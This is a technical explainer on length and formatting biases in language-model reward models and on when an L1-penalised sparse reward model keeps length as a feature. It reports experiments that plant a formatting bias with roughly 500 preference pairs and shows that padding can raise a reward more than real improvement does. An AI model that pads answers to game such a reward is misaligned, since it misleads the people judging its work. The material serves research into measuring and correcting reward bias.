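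Completeness in the kettle example depends on what the answer includes, while correctness depends largely on the absence of errors. Length is therefore probably a much better proxy for completeness than for correctness, and the low figures for correctness in HelpSteer2 shouldn't reassure a developer who cares about completeness. Averages over all prompts can mislead for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues found that length carried more weight in PRISM for longer prompts and for controversial topics, so a developer should also compute $R$ separately for the main kinds of prompt.

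### Why a raw reward–length correlation does not prove a bias

A developer can score a collection of answers with an existing reward model and correlate the scores with length. The correlation will often be positive even if the model has no length bias, so a positive result alone doesn't establish bias. Suppose a model rewards only completeness, and completeness has a correlation of 0.5 with length. The reward will also have a correlation of 0.5 with length, even though adding words without making an answer more complete wouldn't change its reward.

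Reward can correlate positively with length even when the model penalises length. Suppose completeness and length each have variance 1 and still have a correlation of 0.5, and the reward is completeness minus 0.2 times length. The reward then has a correlation of about 0.33 with length, because longer answers tend to be more complete and the credit for completeness outweighs the penalty.

Pooling answers to different prompts adds another problem, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine the constant added to the rewards of all answers to a given prompt. If these constants are higher for prompts that call for long answers, reward and length will correlate even when length has no effect on any comparison. Computing the correlation within each prompt removes this problem, but it still doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

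*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mistake for yes-or-no attributes. The obvious way to measure an attribute's effect is to label each answer as having the attribute or not, then subtract one group's average reward from the other's. If negative answers in the evaluation data also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of the typos as well as any effect of sentiment. This method can therefore show a large effect of sentiment for a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

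A better check, though still a correlational one, is to split test pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter than the rejected one. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, using RewardBench, a collection of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. Its accuracy was 90.8% when the preferred answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. The length gap could arise because pairs with a shorter preferred answer are harder. INF-ORM, a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 96.7% and 95.7% on the two length groups, so a strong model can do nearly as well on both, but the pairs with a shorter preferred answer might still be harder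 for weaker models.

### Rewriting only the surface feature

A more direct test changes the feature and leaves the rest of the answer alone. If $y(1)$ is an answer with the attribute and $y(0)$ the same answer without it, the quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

$$\mathbb E\big[R(x,y(1))-R(x,y(0))\big],$$

where $R$ here stands for the reward. Nobody observes both versions of an answer, so researchers ask a language model to write the missing one. The difficulty is that language models also fix typos, tidy the layout and change the tone when asked to change only one thing.

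Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. Suppose the original kettle answer is short and untidy, and the language model returns a long, tidy version. If the reward model scores only tidiness, comparing these two answers would wrongly show an effect of length. The language model is therefore asked to shorten its rewrite, which gives a short, tidy answer. The two rewrites differ only in length, so comparing them correctly gives an estimated effect of zero.

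They prove that the average over many answers is unbiased under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must have the same distribution whichever way the rewrite changes the attribute, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a language model tends to add claims when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used the double rewrite, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the lengthened one also mentions jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and lower levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. A reward model that prefers the longer answer may be rewarding its extra information.

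Their study also shows why a rewriting test needs human judgements. They rewrote answers to increase length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature, and took the majority choice of three people for each pair. Reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Reward models strongly favoured the structured versions, but people favoured them too, so their choices differed on only about 15% of those pairs. On average across the five features, people slightly disliked the added feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the amount of the feature and their choices), while a reward model favoured it (+0.36).

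Formatting is easier to remove than words without changing the content. For each formatting pattern, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made 200 pairs by taking answers that contained the pattern and deleting only that. A model with no preference should choose the formatted version about half the time. FsfairX chose it in 95.5% of pairs for bold type and 68.5% for lists, but only 15% for emojis. A later version of the model, retrained on data designed to reduce other biases, chose bold type less often (77.5%) but lists more often (84%). Developers therefore have to test each surface feature separately.

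In a sparse linear model, a developer can trace every change in score to particular features. For example, they may find that a model with no weight on word count still rewards padding through the number of paragraphs. Before fitting, having people judge the same rewritten pairs tests whether annotators reward length itself. Correlations between features would not reveal that problem.

### Reward models that penalise long answers

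Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on answers whose correctness they could check. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each grade-school maths problem in a set 100 times, and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. If length has no influence, a reward model should rank the expanded correct solution above the incorrect one as often as it does the original.

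The table gives the share of problems on which each model did so. The last column gives the rank correlation between reward and length on a different, more varied set of answers, from RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change in points | Reward–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
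| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |

The DeBERTa model, from 2023, has the familiar bias towards length. It does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length, and it seems accurate when the correct solution is wordy because it rewards the extra words. The four newer models are biased against length, and more often prefer a wrong solution when the correct one is wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove a preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected. Yet all five correlations in the last column are positive. Anyone relying on them would conclude that every model rewards length and might penalise it further, which would make the four newer models worse.

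The comparison isn't perfect, because the correlations come from general prompts and the accuracies from maths, where padding has little value. The verbose solutions are also single rewrites, so some of the change could come from differences other than length. The correlations are much smaller when computed within prompts. With 64 answers to each of 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts, their average size across the five models was 0.10. This suggests that much of the pooled correlation comes from differences between prompts, although the two calculations also used different prompts and answers. Fein and colleagues then used pairs of concise and verbose solutions to remove the length signal from the models.

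### How a few hundred pairs can plant a bias

A surface feature doesn't need to be common in the data to affect the reward. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair containing lists or bold type from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then trained a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the rest. In their deletion test, this model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for a list, always labelling the one with the list as preferred. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer.

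The design makes the bias unusually easy to learn because no other pair contains a list, whereas in ordinary data some answers with lists lose. Still, 500 pairs would barely change an average over the whole dataset, so a developer should count the pairs in which each feature appears as well as measure its overall gap.

In a sparse linear model, the L1 penalty would remove such a feature only if $\lambda$ is at least as large as the slope of the loss at zero weight. The two answers in each planted pair differ only in the list, so no other weight affects the gap between their scores. If the list feature has a root mean square of 1 and appears nowhere else, the slope is $\tfrac12\sqrt q$, or about 0.042 for $q=0.007$. Yao and colleagues used a penalty of $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.009 for 3,200 comparisons. With the feature scaled this way, a penalty of that size would keep it. This calculation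 assumes an idealised case, and the planting experiment itself involved only dense models.

### What reward models memorise and what they overgeneralise

The correlations in a dataset may also reflect how it was assembled. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such artefacts by training reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 random subsets of the same data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they compared the probability that models trained on it gave to the human choice with the probability from models that hadn't seen it. A large difference means the models got the pair right by memorising it.

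They did this for PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and for COMMUNITY, a second set of human preferences with about 137,000. They then described each pair by 84 features, each calculated as the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's. They trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from these features and from information about the users and the origin of the answers. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. In COMMUNITY, where a single model wrote all the answers, an important predictor was the user's education group. Nearly all members of the relevant group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues consider that the likelier explanation. We learn little from either predictor about what makes an answer good.

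Length showed a different pattern. On unseen pairs, the models did well when people had chosen the longer or more complex answer and badly when they had chosen the simpler one. They got pairs with simpler chosen answers right mainly after training on those same pairs. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs had brief chosen answers, some of a single word. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models overgeneralise the preference for length and memorise the exceptions. They caution that their results are associations, not causal estimates, and each score on an unseen pair rests on only five models.

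A sparse linear model with a few dozen weights can memorize few individual exceptions, so it would probably get most of them wrong even in training. That makes the error easier to notice than in a dense model, where high training accuracy can hide it. But a sparse model can still learn which chatbot wrote an answer if its features capture the chatbot's style. When a strong chatbot writes longer and better answers, authorship alone creates a correlation between length and quality in the pair differences.

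Recomputing the correlation matrix using only pairs of answers from the same chatbot shows how much the correlations depend on the mix of chatbots. PRISM has such pairs in the later turns of each conversation, where people compared two answers from the same model. In those turns, Chen and colleagues found that one additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 1.84 points higher, about a third of the first-turn figure. Comparing answers from the same model may not explain the whole drop, because later turns differ in other ways and the first-turn estimate already adjusted for each model's average rating. A sparse reward model could still pick up the remaining association between length and preference.

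## Predicting when the penalty keeps a surface feature

Under ideal conditions, the correlations between pair differences are enough to predict whether an L1 penalty will keep length. The candidate features must include every quality attribute that affects people's choices, the developer must measure each one exactly, and length must have a true weight of zero. With enough data, any weight left on length then comes from the penalty itself. Noisy measurements of quality would make the penalty more likely to keep length. The results below come from general statistics, not from experiments on reward models.

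### Deriving the irrepresentable condition

Squared loss is the easiest place to start. Suppose annotators report a numerical score difference for each pair, equal to $w^{*\top}d$ plus random error, and scale every feature so that its pair difference has a root mean square of 1. With unlimited data the errors average out, and the Lasso minimises

$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^\top R\,(w-w^*)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j| ,$$

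where $R$ is the matrix of correlations between pair differences. The slope of the loss is $R(w-w^*)$. At the minimum, a feature with a non-zero weight has a slope of size exactly $\lambda$, opposite in sign to the weight, since otherwise a small change in the weight would lower the total. A feature with zero weight can have a slope of any size up to $\lambda$.

Let $S$ be the set of quality attributes and $s$ the signs of their true weights. Let $R_{SS}$ hold the correlations among the attributes and $a$ the correlations of length with each of them. Now suppose the fit is right, with correctly signed weights on all the attributes and none on length. The slopes for the attributes then give

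$$R_{SS}(\hat w_S-w^*_S)=-\lambda s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat w_S=w_S^*-\lambda R_{SS}^{-1}s .$$

The slope in length's direction is

$$a^\top(\hat w_S-w_S^*)=-\lambda\,\theta^\top s,\qquad \theta=R_{SS}^{-1}a ,$$

where $\theta$ holds the coefficients from regressing length on the quality attributes. Length can stay at zero only if this slope is no steeper than $\lambda$. The irrepresentable condition is the strict version of that requirement,

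$$|\theta^\top s|<1 ,$$

and it has to hold for every irrelevant feature. To compute $\theta^\top s$, a developer regresses length on the attributes, flips the sign of any coefficient whose attribute should lower the score, and adds the coefficients up.

The penalty $\lambda$ cancels out, so tuning it doesn't help. A smaller penalty makes length easier to include, but it also shrinks the quality weights less, which leaves less for length to explain. Both effects are proportional to $\lambda$. Zhao and Yu (2006) give the same explanation in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*: the Lasso shrinks the relevant weights too much, and irrelevant features enter the model to compensate.

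Zhao and Yu named the condition and proved that it is "almost necessary and sufficient" for selecting the right features. If the sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin and the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, the probability of finding the right features with the right signs tends to 1. If the sum exceeds 1, that probability cannot tend to 1, even if the analyst picks the best penalty after seeing the data. The "almost" covers borderline cases in which the sum equals 1 or approaches it as the sample grows. Their proof of sufficiency extends to a number of features that grows with the sample, but their proof of necessity assumes a fixed number, and they found it hard to extend.

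Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, reached the same condition independently and called it neighbourhood stability. With unlimited data and no penalty, the fit has exactly the right features. If that set is stable, meaning that some tiny penalty leaves it unchanged, the sum cannot exceed 1. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives the exact requirements for a finite sample with noise, and remarks that if they fail without noise, there is little hope of meeting them with noise.

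Zhao and Yu also checked how sharp the boundary is in practice. They simulated 100 sets of correlated features, each with 32 features of which 5 mattered, and ran the Lasso 1,000 times on each set with 100 observations and little noise. They counted a run as a success if any penalty gave the right features and signs. The success rate fell most steeply as the sum rose past 1. It was close to 100% for sums well below 0.8, and success was unlikely for sums well above 1.3.

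### One attribute is safe, several may not be

With a single quality attribute, $\theta$ is that attribute's correlation with length, so the condition holds at any correlation between −1 and 1. If completeness alone drives preferences, the Lasso can exclude length even at a correlation of 0.95, given enough data and a suitable penalty. The Lasso is therefore more likely to wrongly keep a feature that correlates moderately with several attributes than one that nearly duplicates a single attribute.

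Zhao and Yu's smallest example of failure has two relevant features. They drew $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently and built an irrelevant third feature from them,

$$x_3=\tfrac23x_1+\tfrac23x_2+\tfrac13e ,$$

with $e$ as independent noise. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the sum was $\tfrac23+\tfrac23=\tfrac43$. The Lasso selected $x_3$ before either relevant feature and never set it back to zero as they reduced the penalty, with 1,000 observations. When they changed the weights to −2 and 3, the sum became $-\tfrac23+\tfrac23=0$, and with a suitable penalty the Lasso left $x_3$ out. The correlations between the features were the same both times.

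In a reward model, the penalty is therefore most likely to keep length when longer answers tend to be better in every respect. If longer answers are more complete but also contain more errors, these effects partly cancel in the sum. The rubric results described earlier suggest that little of this cancellation may occur, because length correlated with meeting criteria that require something to be present but not with avoiding faults. The risk would be greatest with several separate attributes that all concern what an answer includes.

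### Length and three quality attributes

Suppose people judge the kettle answers on whether they include every step, explain the reasons and warn about hazards. Suppose also that these three attributes are uncorrelated, and that each has a true weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with length. Together they explain only $3\times0.4^2=48\%$ of the variance of length, but their correlations with length add up to 1.2, so the condition fails.

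The order in which features enter shows what goes wrong. When all weights are zero, the slope is, up to sign, 1 for each attribute and $0.4+0.4+0.4=1.2$ for length. As the penalty falls, length therefore enters first, at $\lambda=1.2$. It is the best single predictor of the true score, with a correlation of $1.2/\sqrt3\approx0.69$ against 0.58 for each attribute. While length is alone in the model, its weight is $1.2-\lambda$, and each attribute's remaining slope is

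$$1-0.4\,(1.2-\lambda)=0.52+0.4\lambda .$$

This reaches $\lambda$ at $\lambda=0.52/0.6\approx0.867$, where all three attributes enter. Below that point, each attribute's weight is $1-1.154\lambda$ and length's is $0.385\lambda$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on each attribute | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.867 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
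| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Between penalties of 1.2 and 0.867, the model rewards only length, although the features include perfect measures of everything people care about. Length keeps the largest weight until $\lambda$ falls to 0.65, and its weight reaches zero only when $\lambda$ does. A developer who wants a single-feature model will therefore get length. If the attributes' true weights differ slightly, the attributes enter the model one at a time, and a developer who stops at three features will get length and two of the attributes.

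If length's correlation with each attribute is 0.3 instead, the sum is 0.9. The attributes then enter first, at $\lambda=1$, each with weight $1-\lambda$. The slope for length is $0.9\lambda$, which is always less than $\lambda$, so length never enters. A change in correlation that a developer would hardly notice in a table can therefore determine whether the penalty always keeps length or never keeps it.

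The sizes of the true weights affect when length enters the model, but only their signs affect whether it stays as the penalty approaches zero. If one attribute had a weight of 3, for instance, it would enter before length, but at a correlation of 0.4 length would still enter later and stay.

*Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) solves this case for any number $k$ of uncorrelated attributes that are equally correlated with one irrelevant feature. If that correlation exceeds $1/k$, the condition fails and the chance of selecting the right features is at most one half, whatever the penalty and sample size. The limit is $1/4$ for four attributes, as *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) also shows, and $1/10$ for ten. At a correlation of $1/10$, the ten attributes together explain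 only 10% of the variance of length.

For $k$ uncorrelated attributes with equal positive weights, the sum simplifies to $\sqrt k$ times the correlation between length and overall quality. This makes the condition harder to meet when the features are a language model's hidden coordinates. In the earlier example, completeness was an even blend of 100 uncorrelated coordinates. If length is related to those coordinates only through completeness, the sum is ten times the correlation between length and completeness, so the condition fails at any correlation above 0.1. When completeness was a single feature, the condition held at a correlation of 0.95.

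Correlations among the attributes change the result too, so a developer shouldn't simply add up the entries in length's row of $R$. Suppose the $k$ attributes all have correlation $c$ with one another and correlation $a$ with length. The sum is then

$$\frac{ka}{1+(k-1)c},\qquad\text{which exceeds 1 when}\qquad a>c+\frac{1-c}{k} .$$

With three attributes, $a=0.4$ and $c=0.3$, the sum drops from 1.2 to 0.75 and the condition holds. With $c=-0.2$, as when writers trade one attribute off against another, the sum rises to 2. In this symmetric case, length can break the condition only if it correlates more strongly with the attributes than they do with one another. Attributes that mostly rise and fall together, as some human ratings do, therefore offer some protection.

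A quick but very conservative test requires no regression. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition holds if every correlation in the matrix is below $1/(2k-1)$ by a fixed proportion, where $k$ is the number of relevant features. This limit is 0.2 for three relevant features and about 0.05 for ten.

They also estimated how often the condition holds for random correlation matrices. With 32 features, it held in 83.1% of draws when 4 were relevant, but in only 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 features, it held in 19.5% of draws when 32 were relevant and in none when 64 or more were. These random matrices contain strong chance correlations, so the percentages don't predict how often the condition holds for preference data. They do suggest that a developer with hundreds of candidate features and dozens of relevant ones shouldn't assume it holds.

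### The condition for logistic loss

The slope of the logistic loss is not linear in the weights, but near the true weights it is approximately $H(w-w^*)$, with

$$H=\mathbb E\big[g\,dd^\top\big],\qquad g=\sigma(w^{*\top}d)\,\big(1-\sigma(w^{*\top}d)\big) .$$

The factor $g$ is the curvature of the loss for a pair. It is 0.25 when the true scores are equal, about 0.20 when they differ by one point, 0.10 at two points and 0.02 at four. The derivation then holds for small penalties with $H$ in place of $R$, so correlations among pairs with similar true scores count more than correlations among pairs with very different scores.

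Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, analyse selection with this curvature-weighted matrix. They recover the network of dependencies between two-valued variables, such as politicians' yes-or-no votes, by running an L1-penalised logistic regression of each variable on the rest. They prove that this method finds every variable's true neighbours if $H$ meets conditions like those for the Lasso and the sample is large enough. Pair differences are not two-valued, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a reward model, but $H$ plays the same role.

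The weighting often makes no difference. Since length has no true weight, $g$ depends only on the quality attributes. If the average of length given those attributes is linear, $\mathbb E[d_\ell\mid d_S]=\theta^\top d_S$, then

$$H_{\ell S}=\mathbb E\big[g\,d_\ell\,d_S^\top\big]=\theta^\top\,\mathbb E\big[g\,d_S\,d_S^\top\big]=\theta^\top H_{SS} ,$$

and regressing length on the attributes gives the same $\theta$ with or without the weights. Jointly normal pair differences satisfy this, so the sums of 1.2 and 0.9 carry over to logistic loss. At a correlation of 0.4 length also enters first again, because its average chosen-minus-rejected difference is 1.2 times that of any attribute.

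The weights matter when the relationship between length and quality is not linear. Suppose length rises steadily with quality among similar answers but levels off when one answer is far better. The unweighted regression then includes the flat part at full weight and gives too low a sum. If the correlation instead comes mostly from lopsided pairs, such as a full answer against a one-line refusal, the unweighted sum is too high. The true scores are unknown, but a developer can compute $g$ from the scores of a preliminary fit.

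Conditions of this kind are also standard for losses other than logistic loss. *A pivotal transform for the high-dimensional location-scale model* (2025) assumes one to guarantee selection with a newer loss function. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) discusses a generalised version and warns that the margin below 1 can be so thin that it is hard to both select the right model and keep estimation errors small.

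### How large the weights and the sample must be

The irrepresentable condition keeps irrelevant features out, but it doesn't ensure that the relevant ones get in. For that, as Gauraha and Parui point out, the true weights must also be large enough. The formula for $\hat w_S$ shows how large. Attribute $j$ keeps a weight of the right sign only if

$$|w^*_j|>\lambda\,\big|\big(R_{SS}^{-1}s\big)_j\big| ,$$

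which for uncorrelated attributes is just the soft-thresholding rule that the true weight must exceed the penalty.

A developer can't recover weak attributes just by making the penalty tiny, because in a finite sample irrelevant features also fit some of the noise. The noise in each feature's slope is of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation of the annotators' errors, and the largest noise across $p$ features is of order $\sigma\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$. The penalty has to exceed that, and the relevant weights have to exceed the penalty. According to Javanmard and Montanari, early results required relevant weights of at least order $\sqrt{k/n}$, and Wainwright reduced this to $\sigma\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ for a broad class of correlation matrices. No method can reliably detect weights much smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so a quality attribute with half the weight takes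 about four times as many comparisons to find.

The penalty of $0.5/\sqrt n$ that Yao and colleagues used for their frozen reward model shrinks too fast to guarantee selecting the right features, because it stays the same multiple of the noise as the number of comparisons grows. Penalties tuned for prediction also tend to be too small. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example in which only two variables are correlated and the rest are independent, yet the penalty that predicts best selects the wrong set with probability tending to one as the sample and the number of variables grow.

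A thin margin below 1 makes the sample requirement much worse. In squared loss with normal errors, length stays out only if the noise in its direction is smaller than $\lambda(1-\theta^\top s)$. If the attributes explain a share $v$ of length's variance, the standard deviation of that noise is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-v)/n}$. Compared with an irrelevant feature that is uncorrelated with quality, excluding length equally reliably at the same penalty takes about

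$$\frac{1-v}{(1-\theta^\top s)^2}$$

times as many pairs. For the three attributes at a correlation of 0.3, this is $0.73/0.1^2=73$. For a single attribute at a correlation of 0.95, it is about 39. So length is harder to exclude when it is modestly correlated with three attributes than when it nearly duplicates one, even though the condition holds in both cases. A developer with fewer pairs can raise the penalty instead, at the cost of losing weaker quality attributes.

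For independent normal features and squared loss, Wainwright found a sharp threshold. If the weights are large enough, the Lasso finds the right $k$ of $p$ features with high probability once $n$ is somewhat above

$$2k\log(p-k)+k+1 ,$$

and fails with high probability somewhat below it. With 100 relevant features among 2,048 candidates, that is about 1,600 observations. Ravikumar and colleagues' guarantee for logistic regression is weaker, requiring a sample of order $k^3\log p$, or $k^2\log p$ if the sample's own curvature-weighted matrix meets the conditions. Doubling the number of relevant features therefore roughly doubles the required sample in Wainwright's setting, but multiplies it by eight in theirs. The gap may reflect the proof technique more than the real difficulty.

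Small samples can also create the correlations that cause this problem. In *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) simulated independent features and found that, with 50 observations and 1,000 or more features, a few unrelated features can closely match another by chance. A developer with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred comparisons could therefore select a surface feature that has no lasting relationship with quality.

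### What the fit gets right when the condition fails

A sparse reward model can still be useful when the condition fails. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) shows that the error in the weights can still tend to zero if small groups of features are not too close to collinear and $k\log p$ is small compared with $n$. With high probability, the Lasso then keeps every important feature, plus some extra ones with very small weights. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) also bounds the number of features selected under milder conditions.

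The three-attribute example behaves this way at low penalties. At $\lambda=0.05$, one standard deviation of an attribute is worth 0.94 points and one of length is worth 0.019, so an answer would need about 49 standard deviations of extra length to make up for being one standard deviation lower on an attribute. Ordinary answers almost never differ that much in length. The weight left on length matters more if a language model can keep adding text to raise its score.

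At higher penalties the Lasso can miss relevant features while still keeping irrelevant ones. Javanmard and Montanari tested the Lasso on data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with 106 attributes. They treated 13 attributes as relevant because those had the largest weights in an unpenalised fit to all the communities, then ran the Lasso on random samples of 85 communities. In the sample they report, a penalty of 0.08 kept 4 of the 13 relevant attributes and 4 irrelevant ones, while a penalty of 0.01 kept 10 relevant and 8 irrelevant ones.

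Their remedy is to refit the selected features without a penalty and keep only those with the largest weights. In the three-attribute example with unlimited data, the refit gives each attribute a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. They prove that this works for correlations above $1/k$, up to nearly $1/\sqrt k$, the highest possible when the attributes are uncorrelated. For three attributes, this raises the limit from 0.33 to almost 0.58. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) also reports that dropping small weights and refitting often improves selection, under conditions much less restrictive than the irrepresentable condition.

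But refitting helps only if the first fit kept the quality attributes. At a penalty of 0.9, the example model keeps only length, and an unpenalised refit raises length's weight from 0.3 to 1.2. A developer who plans to refit should therefore start with a penalty low enough to let in too many features.

Another option is to penalise features unequally. If the penalty is $m\lambda$ on length and $\lambda$ on the attributes, the condition becomes $|\theta^\top s|<m$, so a penalty 1.5 times as large on length would exclude it in the example. This is easy to do once the developer has identified the surface feature, but a correlated surface feature with the ordinary penalty could take its place. The adaptive Lasso instead sets the penalties from the data, with larger penalties on features that had small weights in a preliminary fit. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove, in *Stability Selection*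 (2008), that randomly varying the penalties across repeated fits can restore correct selection when the condition fails.

*Sparsistent Model Discovery* (Tod, Both and Kusters, 2021) shows that adaptive penalties can help or hurt. The paper used the Lasso to recover known physical equations from a list of candidate terms. For a wave equation, the largest sum was 1.69, and the Lasso kept a spurious term at every penalty even though the data contained no noise. Adaptive penalties reduced that sum almost to zero. But for a chaotic equation with 1% noise, adaptive penalties raised the largest sum from 1.38 to 1.77, presumably because the preliminary weights were poor.

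### Estimating the condition when the relevant features are unknown

The condition depends on which features are truly relevant, which the developer doesn't yet know. With hand-defined attributes, the developer has already decided which features should count as quality and whether each should raise or lower the score, and can reasonably use those decisions instead. They can then scale the pair differences, regress each surface feature on the quality attributes without an intercept, and add up the signed coefficients. Repeating this on resampled pairs shows how uncertain the sum is, which matters because sums of 0.9 and 1.2 lead to opposite predictions.

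The developer's list may not match what annotators respond to. If annotators ignore one of the three attributes in the example, the sum over the other two is 0.8 and the condition holds. The sum is therefore worth computing for several plausible subsets. Adding the absolute values of the coefficients gives the worst case over all possible signs.

There is no such list for hidden coordinates or unlabelled autoencoder features, so Tod and colleagues suggest running a selection method first, treating the selected features as the relevant ones, and computing the largest sum of absolute coefficients for any feature left out. A result above 1 is a reason to distrust the selection, but they warn that a result below 1 doesn't prove it right.

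The three-attribute example shows that a low value can be misleading. At a penalty of 0.9, the Lasso selects only length. Regressing each omitted attribute on length gives a coefficient of 0.4, so the model comfortably passes the check even though it contains no quality attribute. Refitting length alone without the penalty would reveal the mistake. Length would then have its best weight of 1.2, and each omitted attribute would still have a covariance of 0.52 with the part of the score that length doesn't explain.

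## When quality is unmeasured or measured with error

The irrepresentable condition assumes that every aspect of quality is measured exactly, but a completeness rating comes from an annotator or another language model and will contain mistakes. Length then carries information about quality that the rating misses, so the best possible prediction gives length some weight even with unlimited comparisons and no penalty.

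### Length as a second measurement of quality

Take squared loss and unlimited data again. Let $q$ be the true difference in quality between two answers, with variance 1, and suppose annotators report score differences equal to $q$ plus random error. The developer can't observe $q$ and has only a rating $m=q+u$, whose error $u$ is independent of quality and length. The reliability of the rating is the share of its variance that comes from $q$,

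$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+\operatorname{Var}(u)} .$$

Length has variance 1 and correlation $r$ with $q$. Once the developer scales the rating to variance 1, its correlation is $\sqrt\kappa$ with true quality and $r\sqrt\kappa$ with length. An unpenalised fit then gives the weights

$$w_{\text{length}}=\frac{r(1-\kappa)}{1-\kappa r^2},\qquad w_{\text{rating}}=\frac{\sqrt\kappa\,(1-r^2)}{1-\kappa r^2} .$$

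The reward model gives length some weight unless the rating is perfect or length is unrelated to quality. If two answers about a kettle receive the same completeness rating, the longer one is probably more complete, because the rater may have missed a step.

With a reliability of 0.25 and $r=0.6$, the weights are 0.495 for length and 0.352 for the rating. The rating alone explains 25% of the variance in true quality, length alone explains 36%, and the two together explain 47%. A developer who judges the model by its accuracy on held-out pairs will therefore want to keep length.

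The incentives for a language model trained on this reward are much worse, because padding an answer raises its score 2.8 times as much as improving it. Lengthening an answer by one standard deviation without improving it raises the score by 0.495. Improving its true quality by one standard deviation at the same length raises the score by only 0.176, because the reward gives the noisy rating little weight.

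An L1 penalty can drop the rating altogether. When all weights are zero, the slopes are $r$ for length and $\sqrt\kappa$ for the rating, so length enters first if $r>\sqrt\kappa$. In the example it enters at a penalty of 0.6. While length is alone in the model, the rating's remaining slope is

$$0.5-0.3\,(0.6-\lambda)=0.32+0.3\lambda ,$$

which reaches $\lambda$ at about 0.457. For penalties between 0.457 and 0.6, the model rewards only length. The table shows how this changes with reliability when $r=0.6$.

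| Reliability of the rating | Length's weight, no penalty | Rating's weight, no penalty | Penalty at which length enters | Penalty at which the rating enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Never | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.169 | 0.804 | 0.259 | 0.894 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.552 | 0.521 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.352 | 0.600 | 0.457 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | Never |

When the pair differences are jointly normal, logistic loss preserves the order in which the features enter the model and the ratio between their unpenalised weights. Both weights are somewhat smaller, and the features enter at lower penalties.

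The last row of the table is equivalent to having no measurement of quality. The same thing happens when a list of features covers most of quality but leaves something out. Suppose no feature measures hazard warnings in the earlier example, where steps, reasons and warnings each have a correlation of 0.4 with length. An unpenalised fit then gives length a weight of $0.4/0.68\approx0.59$, because length is the only feature with any information about warnings, and the weights on steps and reasons fall from 1 to 0.76. This happens even though the irrepresentable sum over the two measured attributes is 0.8, which looks safe.

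### Why a smaller penalty lets length in

Suppose the fit keeps the rating and leaves length out. The rating then has weight $\sqrt\kappa-\lambda$, and length can stay at zero only if

$$r\sqrt\kappa+\frac{r(1-\kappa)}{\lambda}\le1 .$$

The first term is the irrepresentable sum, computed with the noisy rating. The second comes from measurement error and grows as the penalty shrinks. At a reliability of 0.8, penalties between 0.259 and 0.894 select only the rating, and smaller ones also select length. Developers usually reduce the penalty as they collect more comparisons, so collecting more data can cause a model that had correctly excluded length to include it. If $\kappa$ is below $r^2$, any penalty high enough to exclude length also excludes the rating.

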